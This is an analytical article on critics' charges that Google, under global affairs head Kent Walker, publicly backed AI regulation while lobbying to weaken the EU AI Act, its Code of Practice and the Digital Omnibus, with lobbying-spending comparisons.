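# Critics' assessments of Google's AI lobbying under Kent Walker

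## Kent Walker's role, Google's public position and its lobbying budget

Kent Walker is president of global affairs at Google and its parent company, Alphabet. He oversees Google's legal department, government lobbying and content policy. For years he has publicly said that governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Critics accuse Google of working at the same time to weaken the binding rules that governments proposed. Their evidence comes mainly from the making of the European Union's AI Act (proposed by the European Commission in April 2021 and agreed by negotiators in December 2023), later European arguments over how to apply and amend that law, and fights over chatbot bills in US states in 2026.

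Walker joined Google in 2006, after working as a federal prosecutor and then as an executive at Netscape, AOL and eBay. He was general counsel, the company's top lawyer, before taking the global affairs post. According to the biography in *AI's Promise for Security and Prosperity*, his 2024 essay for the Aspen Institute, a US policy forum, he led Google's advocacy on competition, content, copyright and privacy. He also oversaw the creation in 2018 of Google's AI Principles, its internal rules for the technology, and later became chair of the company's AI Responsibility Council.

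### The responsibility team

In late August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported a change that would bring those two jobs closer together. About 90 people who assess the risks of AI would move from Google DeepMind, which develops the company's most advanced models, to global affairs. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which draws on the Journal's report, the team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how chatbots affect the people who talk to them. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) described the transfer as part of a wider reorganisation in early September.

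Some members of the team objected. They feared for the independence of their research, and they expected to lose contact with the developers of Gemini, Google's main family of models, which would make it harder to work out what to look for. Some asked to join research teams staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. In its statement to the Journal, Google said that many of its teams work on safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

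Google had given nearly the opposite reason for an earlier move. In April 2024, it announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was putting its Responsible AI teams into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The two moves may not have involved the same people, and by then Google had already put other responsibility staff into a central Trust and Safety team, so it never held that all such work belonged in the laboratory. Still, the 2024 reasoning supports the staff who objected in 2026, because it suggests that distance from the developers harms the work.

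Google has also made a promise that depends on this kind of testing. Helen King, DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that if a model reached a critical capability level and Google lacked the right safeguards, "then we would not be launching". Under the new arrangement, at least some of the people who test for such dangers work in the same division as the company's lobbyists, which is a conflict of interest in principle. But the staff objected before the transfer, so they were predicting harm to the research and had no evidence to report about what Google asks of lawmakers.

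### What Walker has asked for in public

In Brussels in late 2023, when the AI Act was close to agreement, Walker said that AI was "too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well". Hardly anyone disagrees with either point, so his position depends on what he means by regulating "well".

In his Aspen essay, Walker calls on governments to start from existing laws and fill the gaps. He wants democracies to align their laws so that companies do not face conflicting rules. He also asks for copyright exceptions and fair use (the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission) to cover the material developers use to train their models, with a way for website owners to opt out. The copyright request would give AI developers more freedom, though he presents it as part of balanced regulation.

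Walker mainly argues that governments should regulate outputs, meaning what an AI system does in use, and not inputs, meaning how engineers build it. If a bank's AI system turned down loan applicants unfairly, a rule on outputs would punish the unfair refusals, while a rule on inputs would require the developer to use certain data or run certain tests before the bank could use the system. Walker says that the science moves too fast for officials to manage, and that regulators in each industry know its problems best. The obvious objection is that regulators who wait for outputs may act only after the harm is done. The AI Act goes a good way towards regulating inputs, since AI systems for "high-risk" uses such as hiring or policing must meet strict requirements before sale.

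He also opposed a single AI regulator. He wrote that each agency should handle AI in its own field, with a centre of technical expertise at a body like the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In June 2026 Google proposed a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO), an industry-funded body under federal supervision, which is hard to reconcile with his position.

On liability, Walker distinguishes the developer, who builds a model (the "provider" in the AI Act), from the deployer, who puts it into a product, and from the user. He argues that developers cannot foresee every misuse, so their liability should depend on whether they followed a reasonable process and explained the limits of their models. Deployers and users, in his view, should answer for the misuse that they control. This would suit Google as a supplier of models to other companies, but it would help much less where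 Google puts Gemini into its own products, because there it is also the deployer.

### Two versions of the charge

Critics often run together two accusations that need different evidence.

The critics' weaker claim is that Google favours light rules. Public statements are enough to establish this, and the Aspen essay more or less does so. Google would presumably call its position "balanced", but it wants no new AI agency, few rules on how engineers build models and limited liability for developers, which amounts to lighter regulation than the EU adopted.

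The strong version of the criticism is that Google's public support for regulation hides private work against it. To show this, a critic needs a private document containing a specific request from Google, and a public statement from about the same time that conflicts with the request. To charge Walker personally, the critic also needs some sign that he wrote, approved or at least knew of the document, or similar evidence. Proof that Google lobbied in private is not enough, because its private requests may match its public position. For example, Walker has argued under his own name that deployers should carry more of the legal duties, so Google's lobbyists are not contradicting him if they tell an official the same thing in private.

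The difficult cases fall in between. An executive can call for regulation in general while his staff oppose a proposed law clause by clause, without either directly contradicting the other. Whether that counts as hiding depends on how much of its detailed position Google had made public when it mattered. The documents that could show this come mostly from freedom-of-information requests, which are legal demands for official records. These requests cover what Google sent to governments but not what its executives said to one another.

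### Who the critics are

Most of the critics are campaigners. Corporate Europe Observatory, in Brussels, and LobbyControl, in Germany, investigate corporate lobbying and press for tighter limits on it. The American Economic Liberties Project fights monopolies and has published a brief arguing for the break-up of Google. Fortune (2026) describes Issue One as a bipartisan political reform group, but the group's language is much harsher than that suggests. Its *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) accuses the industry of an operation to "kill safeguards, stall accountability" and rewrite legislation, though the report's figures come from public filings that anyone can check. Time and NPR, which have also reported on AI lobbying, are news organisations with no legislative programme of their own.

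The groups also write about different companies. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) covers OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, but not Google. A finding about "Big Tech" may not apply to Google, and even one about Google may have nothing to do with Walker.

### The tracker of Kent Walker

The American Economic Liberties Project criticizes Walker by name in an online tracker of his blog posts, essays, interviews and conference appearances, each with a date and a hostile summary. The group last updated it on February 26, 2025, so it does not cover lobbying in 2026. The entries appear under the heading "AI 'Ethics' Lobbying", but they are public statements, and some concern the antitrust case over Google's search engine and have little to do with AI. The tracker contains no private requests to compare with the public ones, so it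 can support only the weak version of the charge.

The American Economic Liberties Project bases its case against Walker's credibility on the deletion of evidence in antitrust litigation. It says that in 2008 Walker, then general counsel, set out a policy under which Google automatically deleted employees' chats after 24 hours and staff moved sensitive discussions into those chats. It quotes Judge James Donato, who presided over the Epic v. Google app store trial, calling Walker's testimony "evasive" and the evidence of suppression the "most serious and disturbing" he had ever seen. Donato told the jury it could presume the deleted material would have hurt Google, and the jury found against Google on every count. In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta said he was "taken aback by the lengths to which Google goes" to avoid leaving a paper trail. He did not adopt the same presumption because he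 had already ruled against Google on the merits.

These are serious criticisms from judges, and a reader might reasonably trust Walker less because of them. However, they concern documents that Google should have kept for litigation, and none involves Walker saying one thing about an AI law and asking for another. If Google's staff learned to leave little in writing, the company probably has few internal records of what it hoped to achieve with a lobbying campaign, and researchers have to work from what it sent to officials.

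Much of the tracker's entry on Walker's Aspen essay is accurate. Walker called for balance and asked regulators not to micromanage computer science. The phrase "AI arms race" is the group's own, but it departs only slightly from the essay, in which Walker wrote of a race and compared it to the space race.

The entry summarizes Walker's view on liability less carefully. It says he argues that liability should shift "onto product deployers and users", but this covers only the second half of his original sentence. In the first half, he says liability regimes should focus on "reasonable development processes and communication of model limits", which are duties of developers. A company that released a model without reasonable testing could still be liable under his proposal. The American Economic Liberties Project is right that Walker wants to shift responsibility towards deployers and users,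 but wrong to present this as a shift of all liability.

Another entry, on a February 2025 blog post, describes AI-enabled science as Walker's "pretext" for seeking taxpayers' money and light-touch regulation. He did ask for public funding of AI science, only months after writing in the Aspen essay that "We don't need government subsidies", though money for public research is not quite a subsidy to Google. The blog post can't establish whether science was a pretext, because that depends on his motives.

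### The lobbying budget

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report each quarter how much they spent and which subjects they raised. Google's many subjects in the second quarter of 2025 included online advertising, AI and piracy, Axios (2025) reported. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported that the five biggest technology companies all lobbied on a similarly wide range of subjects, including digital taxes, trade and privacy. In the last quarter of that year, Google lobbied on at least a dozen federal bills about AI and children's online safety, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026).

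The table below gives the totals in millions of dollars. The last row comes from a different, broader count in Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). The figures for early 2026 are from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

| Quarter | Google | Meta | Amazon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 4.5 | Axios |
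| July–September 2025 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 4.4 | Axios |
| October–December 2025 | 3.4 | 6.5 | 4.6 | Axios |
| January–March 2026 | 2.9 | 7.1 | 4.4 | Axios |
| April–June 2026 | 5.3 (Alphabet) | nearly 6 | not counted | Issue One |

The apparent jump in the last row does not mean that Google's spending rose suddenly in the spring of 2026. Issue One had already reported $4.1 million for Alphabet in the first quarter, in a list republished by the Tech Oversight Project, another campaign group. That is $1.2 million more than Axios gave for Google. The annual totals also differ. Raw Story reported Issue One's 2025 figure for Alphabet as $16.62 million, up 12 percent on the year before. The article *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives Bloomberg's figures for the same year: $13.10 million for Alphabet, $17.89 million for Amazon and $26.29 million for Meta.

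Axios' numbers for the last three quarters of 2025 add up to $10.2 million. To reach Issue One's annual total, Google would have needed to spend $6.4 million in the first quarter, nearly twice as much as in any other quarter. Issue One is probably counting filings that the other two sources leave out, perhaps those of other Alphabet companies.

Whether Google's lobbying spending is growing depends on whose figures are used. The Financial Times, as summarised in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, put it at about $6.5 million for the first half of 2026, roughly level with earlier years. Over the same months OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million. By Issue One's figures, Alphabet's spending rose by more than a quarter between the first and second quarters of 2026, and the number of lobbyists it paid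 went from 88 to 111. On every count Google spends less than Meta, which led the big technology companies again in the third quarter of 2026 with $5.9 million, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Google still spends far more than the newer AI companies.

These totals cover only federal lobbying. They exclude lobbying in state capitals, where the chatbot bills were under consideration, and in Brussels, where the EU keeps a separate register. They also exclude spending by trade associations, which file their own reports. TechNet, whose executive committee included Walker at the time of the Aspen essay, spent $440,000 in the second quarter of 2026, by Issue One's count.

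The totals also do not show how much Google spent on AI. A company reports one sum for the quarter and lists the subjects it lobbied on, without dividing the money among them, so the costs of a meeting about piracy and a meeting about AI liability go into the same figure. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) put "AI lobbying" at a record $130 million for 2025, but any such number depends on how much of each company's total is counted as AI.

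Companies also do not have to state in the filings which side of a bill they took. Suppose Google pressed Congress to fund the technical centre that Walker wants at the standards agency and, in the same month, to drop a liability clause. The two efforts would look identical in the total, so one has to read what Google asked for to find out where it stood on a particular bill. Michael Beckel, who directs Issue One's work on money in politics, told Fortune that companies "want to have friends in Washington who will listen to their perspectives". That is a fair description of what the money buys, but it leaves open what the perspectives are. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, went much further, telling the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". The same article later notes that the companies'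 positions vary and that some favour more oversight.

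## Lobbying on the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2023

Most of Google's known requests on the AI Act concern general-purpose AI, which has many uses and includes the models behind chatbots. The Act sorts AI systems by use, but a general-purpose model has no single use. Lawmakers therefore had to decide how to divide the legal burden between the company that develops a model and the companies that build products with it.

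### A hiring tool built on a Google model

Suppose a small software company adapts one of Google's language models to rank job applications and sells the tool to employers. Hiring is a high-risk use, so someone must check the tool's data, document how it works, arrange for human oversight and assess it before sale. Under the Act, the software company is the provider of the tool and the employer is the deployer. Lobbyists and critics often call the software company a deployer too, which makes their arguments harder to follow.

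The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, left general-purpose AI out of its 2021 proposal. As Mozilla (2022) explained, anyone who adapted a general-purpose model to a specific purpose would take on all the responsibilities of a provider. If a software company adapted a Google model in this way, Google would have had none of those responsibilities.

In 2022 France held the presidency of the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, and proposed duties for the model's developer as well. Google would have had to assess its own model, under milder rules than those for high-risk systems, according to *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report for Corporate Europe Observatory (Schyns, 2023). Some governments objected, and the Council's agreed text of December 2022 left the details for the Commission to settle at least a year and a half later. *The AI Act and its implications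 for LLMs* (Sooder, 2023) notes that the text also exempted developers from obligations if their instructions excluded every high-risk use. To qualify, Google would have had to tell the hiring company not to use its model.

The European Parliament voted on its version in June 2023, after the release of ChatGPT had made general-purpose AI much more prominent. Its Article 28b covered "foundation models", its term for the most important kind of general-purpose AI. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), the article applied to these models whatever their risk category. Google would have had to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. If the model generated text or images, Google would also have had to make clear that the content came from AI and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in its training data. These duties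 would have applied even if nobody used the model for hiring, and the software company would still have had to answer for the hiring tool.

Google's position was close to the Commission's original draft, and it has some merit. When Google trains a model, it does not know whether a customer will use it to rank job applicants or to write poems, so it can hardly check in advance for unfair hiring. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, similarly said in the Time article *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules* (Perrigo, 2023) that the Act's categories fitted badly with models that have no inherent use.

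The software company cannot see or change what Google trained the model on. If the model learned to favour men, the company might detect the bias in its tool but be unable to remove the cause. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, told Time that an exemption would spare the companies that make "extraordinarily important choices" about how the models work. In April 2023, more than 50 institutions and experts signed an open letter against such an exemption.

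### Google's requests in 2022

In April 2022 Marian Croak, Google's vice president for "Responsible AI", spoke at a Politico conference that Google sponsored. Two members of Parliament working on the Act, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, also took part. Croak said that the "balance of responsibility between users, deployers and providers" had to be "better distinguished". Schyns takes this to mean that only companies adapting a model for a specific task should have to comply. Croak's words are vaguer than that, but Google's later papers support the reading.

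Google was more direct in a paper it sent to the Commission on 11 July 2022. It wrote that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" because their developers do not intend them for any specific purpose. It added that the Act's rules on matters such as data governance and transparency "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Google also told the Commission that the French proposal "completely shifts the burden" to developers of general-purpose AI, which was an exaggeration if Schyns describes the proposal correctly.

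Other companies and governments made the same case. Microsoft signed a letter arguing that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI. The US government warned European negotiators in a paper that requiring all developers of such systems to manage the risks would be "very burdensome" and sometimes impossible.

### Google's requests in 2023

After Parliament's vote, Google could no longer expect the Act to exempt general-purpose models altogether, and it began to argue for narrower duties. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* describes a Google paper from early September 2023, which the group obtained from the Swedish government. Google wrote that the law should focus "only on the most capable foundation models", and only when companies deployed them for high-risk uses. Under that rule, Google would have had duties in the hiring example if its model was among the most capable,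 but none if the software company had used the same model to write advertisements.

Google also objected to three of Parliament's disclosure rules:

- It called the disclosure of copyrighted training material "unnecessary and difficult to implement".
- It wanted the transparency duty to apply only to deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, audio or video. That would have left out many chatbots.
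- It opposed reporting on the environmental impact of models, as Meta did.

Corporate Europe Observatory quotes only a few words on each point, so its account gives little idea of Google's reasoning.

By October 2023 the trilogue (the closed negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission) had moved towards a tiered system. All foundation models would have some duties, and negotiators were considering extra duties for "very capable foundation models" and "general purpose AI systems at scale". Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Google wanted the tier for advanced foundation models "to be rejected by the trilogue negotiators".

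In its *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), written that month, Google instead asked negotiators to reject the tier for systems "at scale". It was willing to accept an extra tier for very capable models, provided that test performance determined which models belonged there. The words that Corporate Europe Observatory quotes do not appear in this paper, so the group may have been quoting another version. But the paper does contain the car crash test comparison that the group also attributes to Google, so it seems more likely that the group confused the two tiers.

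Even so, Google offered little. It wanted voluntary codes to settle the details, including which models the tier would cover. It opposed compulsory testing by outsiders, and it proposed that developers disclose how they test their models but not the results. The comparison with crash tests also works against Google, which used it to argue that regulators should look at how a model performs, not how engineers made it. Carmakers in Europe have to pass crash tests before they can sell a new model, but Google called a requirement to test AI products before launch "disproportionate".

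The paper is also inconsistent about risk. In one passage, Google wrote that the most capable models have new abilities "that could present new risks". In another, it defended self-assessment by arguing that foundation models "of any capability" present no concrete risk.

Google had a better argument against using computing power to decide which models needed stricter rules. It wrote that two developers might use the same amount of computing power in training while only one tested its model carefully for safety. Small models such as Mistral 7B had also performed surprisingly well, so a threshold could miss a dangerous model trained with little computing power. This is a serious technical objection, though accepting it would also have helped Google, whose largest models were likely to exceed any threshold.

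### Counting the meetings

Corporate Europe Observatory also counted lobbyists' meetings for its February 2023 report, using records from Parltrack, a project that collects data on the European Parliament. Out of 35,287 lobby meetings, it picked out those with a reference to AI in the title or a related field, or to Parliament's special committee on AI. Schyns reports that by January 2023 members of Parliament had recorded 1,012 such meetings with 551 lobbyists. Google had the most, with 28, followed by the consumer group BEUC with 18 and Microsoft with 14.

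Google's 28 meetings were less than 3 percent of the total, but companies and trade associations together accounted for 56 percent, compared with 13 percent for civil society groups.

The figures for 2023 are more lopsided. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and lobbyists. Companies and trade associations had 84 of them, civil society groups had 12 and academics had one. Google had 10. According to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met three commissioners in a single day.

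These counts have several weaknesses, most of which Schyns acknowledges. Only the members of Parliament who led work on the Act for their political groups had to report meetings. Some did so only after Corporate Europe Observatory contacted them, and two reported none. Parliamentary assistants, who do much of the drafting, did not have to report anything. The keyword search would miss a meeting about the Act if the record did not mention AI, and would include a meeting about AI that was unrelated to the Act. The Parliament data also go back to 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the Act.

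The lack of comparable data for the Council matters more. National governments wrote the French proposal, postponed the decision on general-purpose AI in 2022 and nearly blocked an agreement in November 2023, yet their diplomats did not have to declare whom they met. The counts are good evidence that Google had unusual access to Parliament and the Commission, but they don't cover its access to those governments.

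### The start-up groups

Critics also claim that large technology companies spoke through groups that appeared to represent small ones. In September 2022 BSA, a software trade association that Microsoft founded, published a letter urging the EU to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI. Allied for Startups, a network of start-up associations, signed it. Its sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

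Sebastiano Toffaletti, head of the European Digital SME Alliance, told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some small businesses in his network to sign the letter. The alliance advised them not to. If Google had no duties, companies like the maker of the hiring tool would have to do more, so it seems odd for a start-up group to support the exemption.

Allied for Startups denied that its sponsors decided its positions. It said that sponsors had no voting rights, that it consulted its member associations on every position, and that "many European startups" would also fall under the proposed duties. The last point is reasonable because a start-up developing its own model would have benefited from the exemption just as Google would. Three members of Parliament had earlier named Allied for Startups, among others, in a complaint about "covert misleading ways" of influencing lawmakers,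 but that complaint concerned the Digital Services Act. The evidence shows that Google helped to fund a group that agreed with it, but not that Google told the group what to say or was among the companies that approached small businesses.

### What Time reported

Two articles by Billy Perrigo in Time brought these arguments to a wider audience. In the April 2023 article, Perrigo quoted Google's July 2022 paper and reported its argument that a high-risk label could harm consumers and hamper innovation. Google did not respond in time for publication, and it had not responded to Corporate Europe Observatory's report either.

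In the June article, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) accused OpenAI of saying one thing in public and lobbying for another. He contrasted chief executive Sam Altman's public calls for regulation with a paper that OpenAI had sent to officials in September 2022. He also identified changes OpenAI had asked for that later appeared in Parliament's text. He mentioned Google only in passing, as a company that had made similar arguments about who should comply. The article is therefore no evidence that Google misled the public.

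### Public and private positions

Google had been making its main argument publicly since before the AI Act existed. In May 2020 it published a blog post under Walker's name, *Responding to the European Commission’s AI white paper*. He asked for a "more carefully nuanced definition" of high-risk AI and for existing regulators to review such systems where they could. He wanted companies to assess their own systems before launch where no existing rules applied. Rappler reported that Google, in its public submission that week, asked for a narrower definition of AI and opposed wider liability. Croak later spoke about the division of responsibility at a conference with two of the Act's negotiators in the room.

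The private papers mostly fit this record. In October 2023 Google told governments to judge models by the risk of their outputs rather than the size of their inputs. Walker argues almost exactly the same thing under his own name.

The public knew much less about the details. When Google called for balanced rules, it did not indicate that it wanted to drop environmental reporting, or that it considered some of the Act's main requirements impossible for general-purpose models to meet. Official records also came out slowly. In December 2024, a year after negotiators had agreed the law, Lisanne van Vucht filed the request *2023-10-04 Google Meeting*, about a meeting on the AI Act between Google and the staff of Thierry Breton, one of the commissioners responsible for the law. The Commission released its report of the meeting in February 2025 at the earliest.

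The charge of concealment therefore holds for particular requests but not for Google's general position. It is weaker still against Walker, because the October paper has no named author and neither Schyns nor Corporate Europe Observatory links him to the other two.

### How much Google got

In February 2023 Schyns thought it "highly unlikely" that the negotiations would produce strict obligations for general-purpose AI. Corporate Europe Observatory went further in its summary of the report, saying the lobbying had "generated the desired results". However, the final Act put binding duties on general-purpose models.

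In the hiring example, Google would have duties whatever the software company did with the model. According to CMS, a law firm, developers must keep technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on their models. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. The Act identifies these models by the computing power used to train them, according to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank. The software company would still have the high-risk duties for the hiring tool.

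The table compares Google's main requests with the result.

| What Google wanted | Final Act |
|---|---|
| No high-risk label for general-purpose models as such | Yes |
| Duties for models only in high-risk uses | No |
| No disclosure of copyrighted training material | No, developers must publish a summary |
| Transparency duty only for deepfakes | No, it also covers chatbots |
| No environmental reporting | Partly, developers must document energy use but need not publish it |
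| No thresholds for computing power | No |
| No compulsory testing by outsiders | Yes, developers may do the required tests themselves |

Google got what it had pressed for hardest in 2022, but most of the detailed requests it made in 2023 failed. Where it succeeded, others had wanted the same thing. Voss, for example, said that a high-risk label for systems like ChatGPT would catch many activities "that are not risky at all". The duties might have been much stricter without the lobbying, since Benifei and his co-negotiator proposed such a label in March 2023 and Parliament later dropped it. Corporate Europe Observatory points out that lobbying meetings peaked that month, but lobbyists would have gone to Parliament while it was making the decision even if they had no effect on it.

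The governments of France, Germany and Italy came closest to removing the binding duties. In November 2023 they proposed codes of conduct with no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Google had made a similar suggestion a month earlier, asking to leave the details to voluntary codes, and had been sending its papers to national governments.

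But France and Germany had their own reasons. France hoped that Mistral AI, a start-up founded that spring, would become a European rival to the American companies, and Germany had similar hopes for Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French minister who advised Mistral, said that Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. Corporate Europe Observatory notes that Mistral's founders had worked at Google and Meta, and that Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt had invested in the company. Those connections may have made the French government more receptive to the industry's arguments. However, a government trying to build a competitor to Google could see for itself that strict rules would be expensive for a new company.

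## The EU Code of Practice and the Digital Omnibus, 2024 to 2026

The AI Act left a code of practice to spell out much of what developers of general-purpose models had to do, including which risks to test for and how thoroughly. Google had asked in 2023 for voluntary codes to settle such questions. While the code was being drafted, Google had another chance to soften duties it had failed to keep out of the Act.

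The European Commission appointed thirteen experts to write the Code. They started in September 2024 and took comments on successive drafts from about 1,000 participants, as Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. Four working groups covered the subject matter. The final version, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*.

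A developer can refuse to sign the Code but still has to obey the Act. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), Nemitz and Oueslati, a former Commission director and a policy researcher, explain that a company that refuses must show that its own methods work equally well, which takes much more effort. Signing does not prove compliance, because only official technical standards create a legal presumption of it. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing. Until standards exist, the Code is the closest there is to an official account of what the duties mean, so weakening it weakens the duties in practice.

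### Who had access to the drafters

In April 2025 two watchdogs, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation of the drafting of the Code. It draws on interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous, and on confidential papers that companies had sent to national governments.

Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs of the working groups. The reported list of invited companies included 15 from the United States, nearly half the total, and Google was one of them. About 350 other organisations could not attend these workshops. In the ordinary meetings, they had to submit questions in advance through an online platform, where participants voted on them, and the Commission's AI Office usually considered the top ten. They could not unmute themselves and could react to other speakers only with emojis. Sources told Corporate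 Europe Observatory that they never received the promised minutes of the developers' workshops. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Developers were outnumbered, but they had a private channel that the other stakeholders lacked.

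There is a reasonable case for such a channel, because developers know how their models work and would have to implement the Code. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible "compromise", since the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society. Neither point explains why the other participants could not see the minutes. A Commission spokesperson told Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had used "the same channels", which is hard to reconcile with workshops for developers only. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati added that a few leading US companies had exclusive access to the latest text, but did not say whether Google was one of them.

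The watchdogs also found that consultancies helping the AI Office had ties to developers. Wavestone worked with Google Cloud, and Google was a paying corporate member of the Centre for European Policy Studies. The consultants collected questions and summarised written comments, so they could have affected what the drafters read, but the watchdogs gave no example of this. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told them that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they might compromise the consultants.

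### What changed between the drafts

The second draft contained two lists of risks. Developers had to look for the "systemic" risks on the first list, such as nuclear risks or loss of human oversight, but only had to consider those on the second. Google and Microsoft each asked the drafters, in identical wording, to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to the second list, and the third draft did so. A developer would then have to check for such discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most powerful capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a rights organisation, objected that developers would decide what was foreseeable.

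This is better evidence than most in the dispute. Google made a precise request in a confidential paper, and the drafters then did what it asked. Google's public calls for balanced rules did not reveal that request. However, Microsoft wanted the same thing. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes from the identical wording that the two companies coordinated, which is likely, though both might have copied a trade association's draft. The drafters' reasons remain unknown, and the investigation does not connect Walker to the paper.

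The changes on copyright are much harder to trace to Google. The second draft required "copyright due diligence" on datasets that developers obtained from others. The third required only "reasonable efforts" to get adequate information about the data. A ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright was also reduced to a duty of reasonable effort. Google and Microsoft had both complained that the earlier measures would "reverse the burden of proof". But BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, called copyright the "make or break" chapter, and a participant from a non-profit said that the industry fought harder over it than over anything else. The Trump administration was also pressing the EU to go easier on American technology companies. Given this other pressure, the drafters might well have weakened the measures without Google's lobbying.

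### Google's decision to sign

Google had cast doubt on whether it would sign the code. On 30 July 2025, three days before the duties for general-purpose models took effect, Walker announced that it would. In Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, he wrote that the final version "comes closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals" than the first. He was still concerned that the rules might depart from EU copyright law, slow approvals or expose trade secrets. Google did not opt out of any measure, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025). The Decoder reported that Meta refused to sign.

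Google's signature does little to answer the critics. Months earlier, a civil society representative had told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters would not give developers everything, "but enough to get them to sign". Google's decision fits that prediction, and Walker said that the text had moved in Google's direction. But his reservations suggest that Google did not get all it wanted, and Meta's refusal to sign shows that the Code was not weak enough to please every company. Because Google had to obey the Act anyway, its signature mainly shows that it preferred the Code to proving compliance some other way. Comparing the final Code with Google's confidential paper would be more informative, but the watchdogs published their investigation three months before the Code was finished.

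Nemitz and Oueslati thought the companies' real leverage was the threat not to sign, because some officials measured the Code's success by its signatures. They pointed out that the Commission could formally adopt the Code without the companies, making it the official benchmark even for those that refused to sign. A year later, the EU gave up this power as part of the Digital Omnibus.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

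The Commission introduced the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 as two proposals, one on data and cybersecurity and one on AI. The European Parliament adopted the agreed text of the AI proposal on 16 June 2026, and it took effect on 27 July as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

The Digital Omnibus mainly delays the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The maker of a hiring tool built on a Google model, for example, now has until 2 December 2027 to meet them, instead of August 2026. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, the deadline is 2 August 2028. The official reason is that the technical standards companies need were not ready. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, according to the European Parliament.

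Some of the other changes also reduce companies' obligations. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, only to support the development of that knowledge. But the regulation also bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and it puts the AI Office in charge of AI built into very large search engines, including Google's. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the AI Act excessive, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says that the EU has only gained time.

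### What Google asked for in public

Walker had campaigned openly for simpler rules. On 1 October 2025 (Varona, 2025, *Alphabet CLO Urges Europe To Clear Hurdles For AI*), he told a Politico conference in Brussels that Europe faced "regulatory complexity". He repeated that governments should oversee outputs, not inputs. He called the coming Omnibus encouraging if it brought "meaningful simplifications" for companies of all sizes, and urged his listeners to answer the Commission's consultation by 14 October. The Currency reported that in Dublin the following February he said Ireland, which was about to take over the EU presidency, should push simplification further.

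Google's answer to the consultation was *Call for evidence Digital Omnibus* (2025). The paper has no company name at the top, but it contains, word for word, the passages that the watchdogs later quoted as Google's. It also shows that Walker mentioned companies of all sizes because Google did not want simplification to be limited to small businesses.

The table compares its five requests on the AI Act with the regulation.

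| Google's request, October 2025 | Regulation of July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Raise the computing threshold for systemic-risk models tenfold, to 10²⁶ operations | Not included |
| Start the transparency duties at least six months after the relevant code is final | Four extra months, only for marking AI-generated content and only for systems already on the market |
| Limit EU copyright duties to acts that EU copyright law governs | Not included |
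| Issue early guidelines that trust companies' own risk assessments, "and/or defer the deadline" | High-risk deadline deferred; guidelines are a separate matter |
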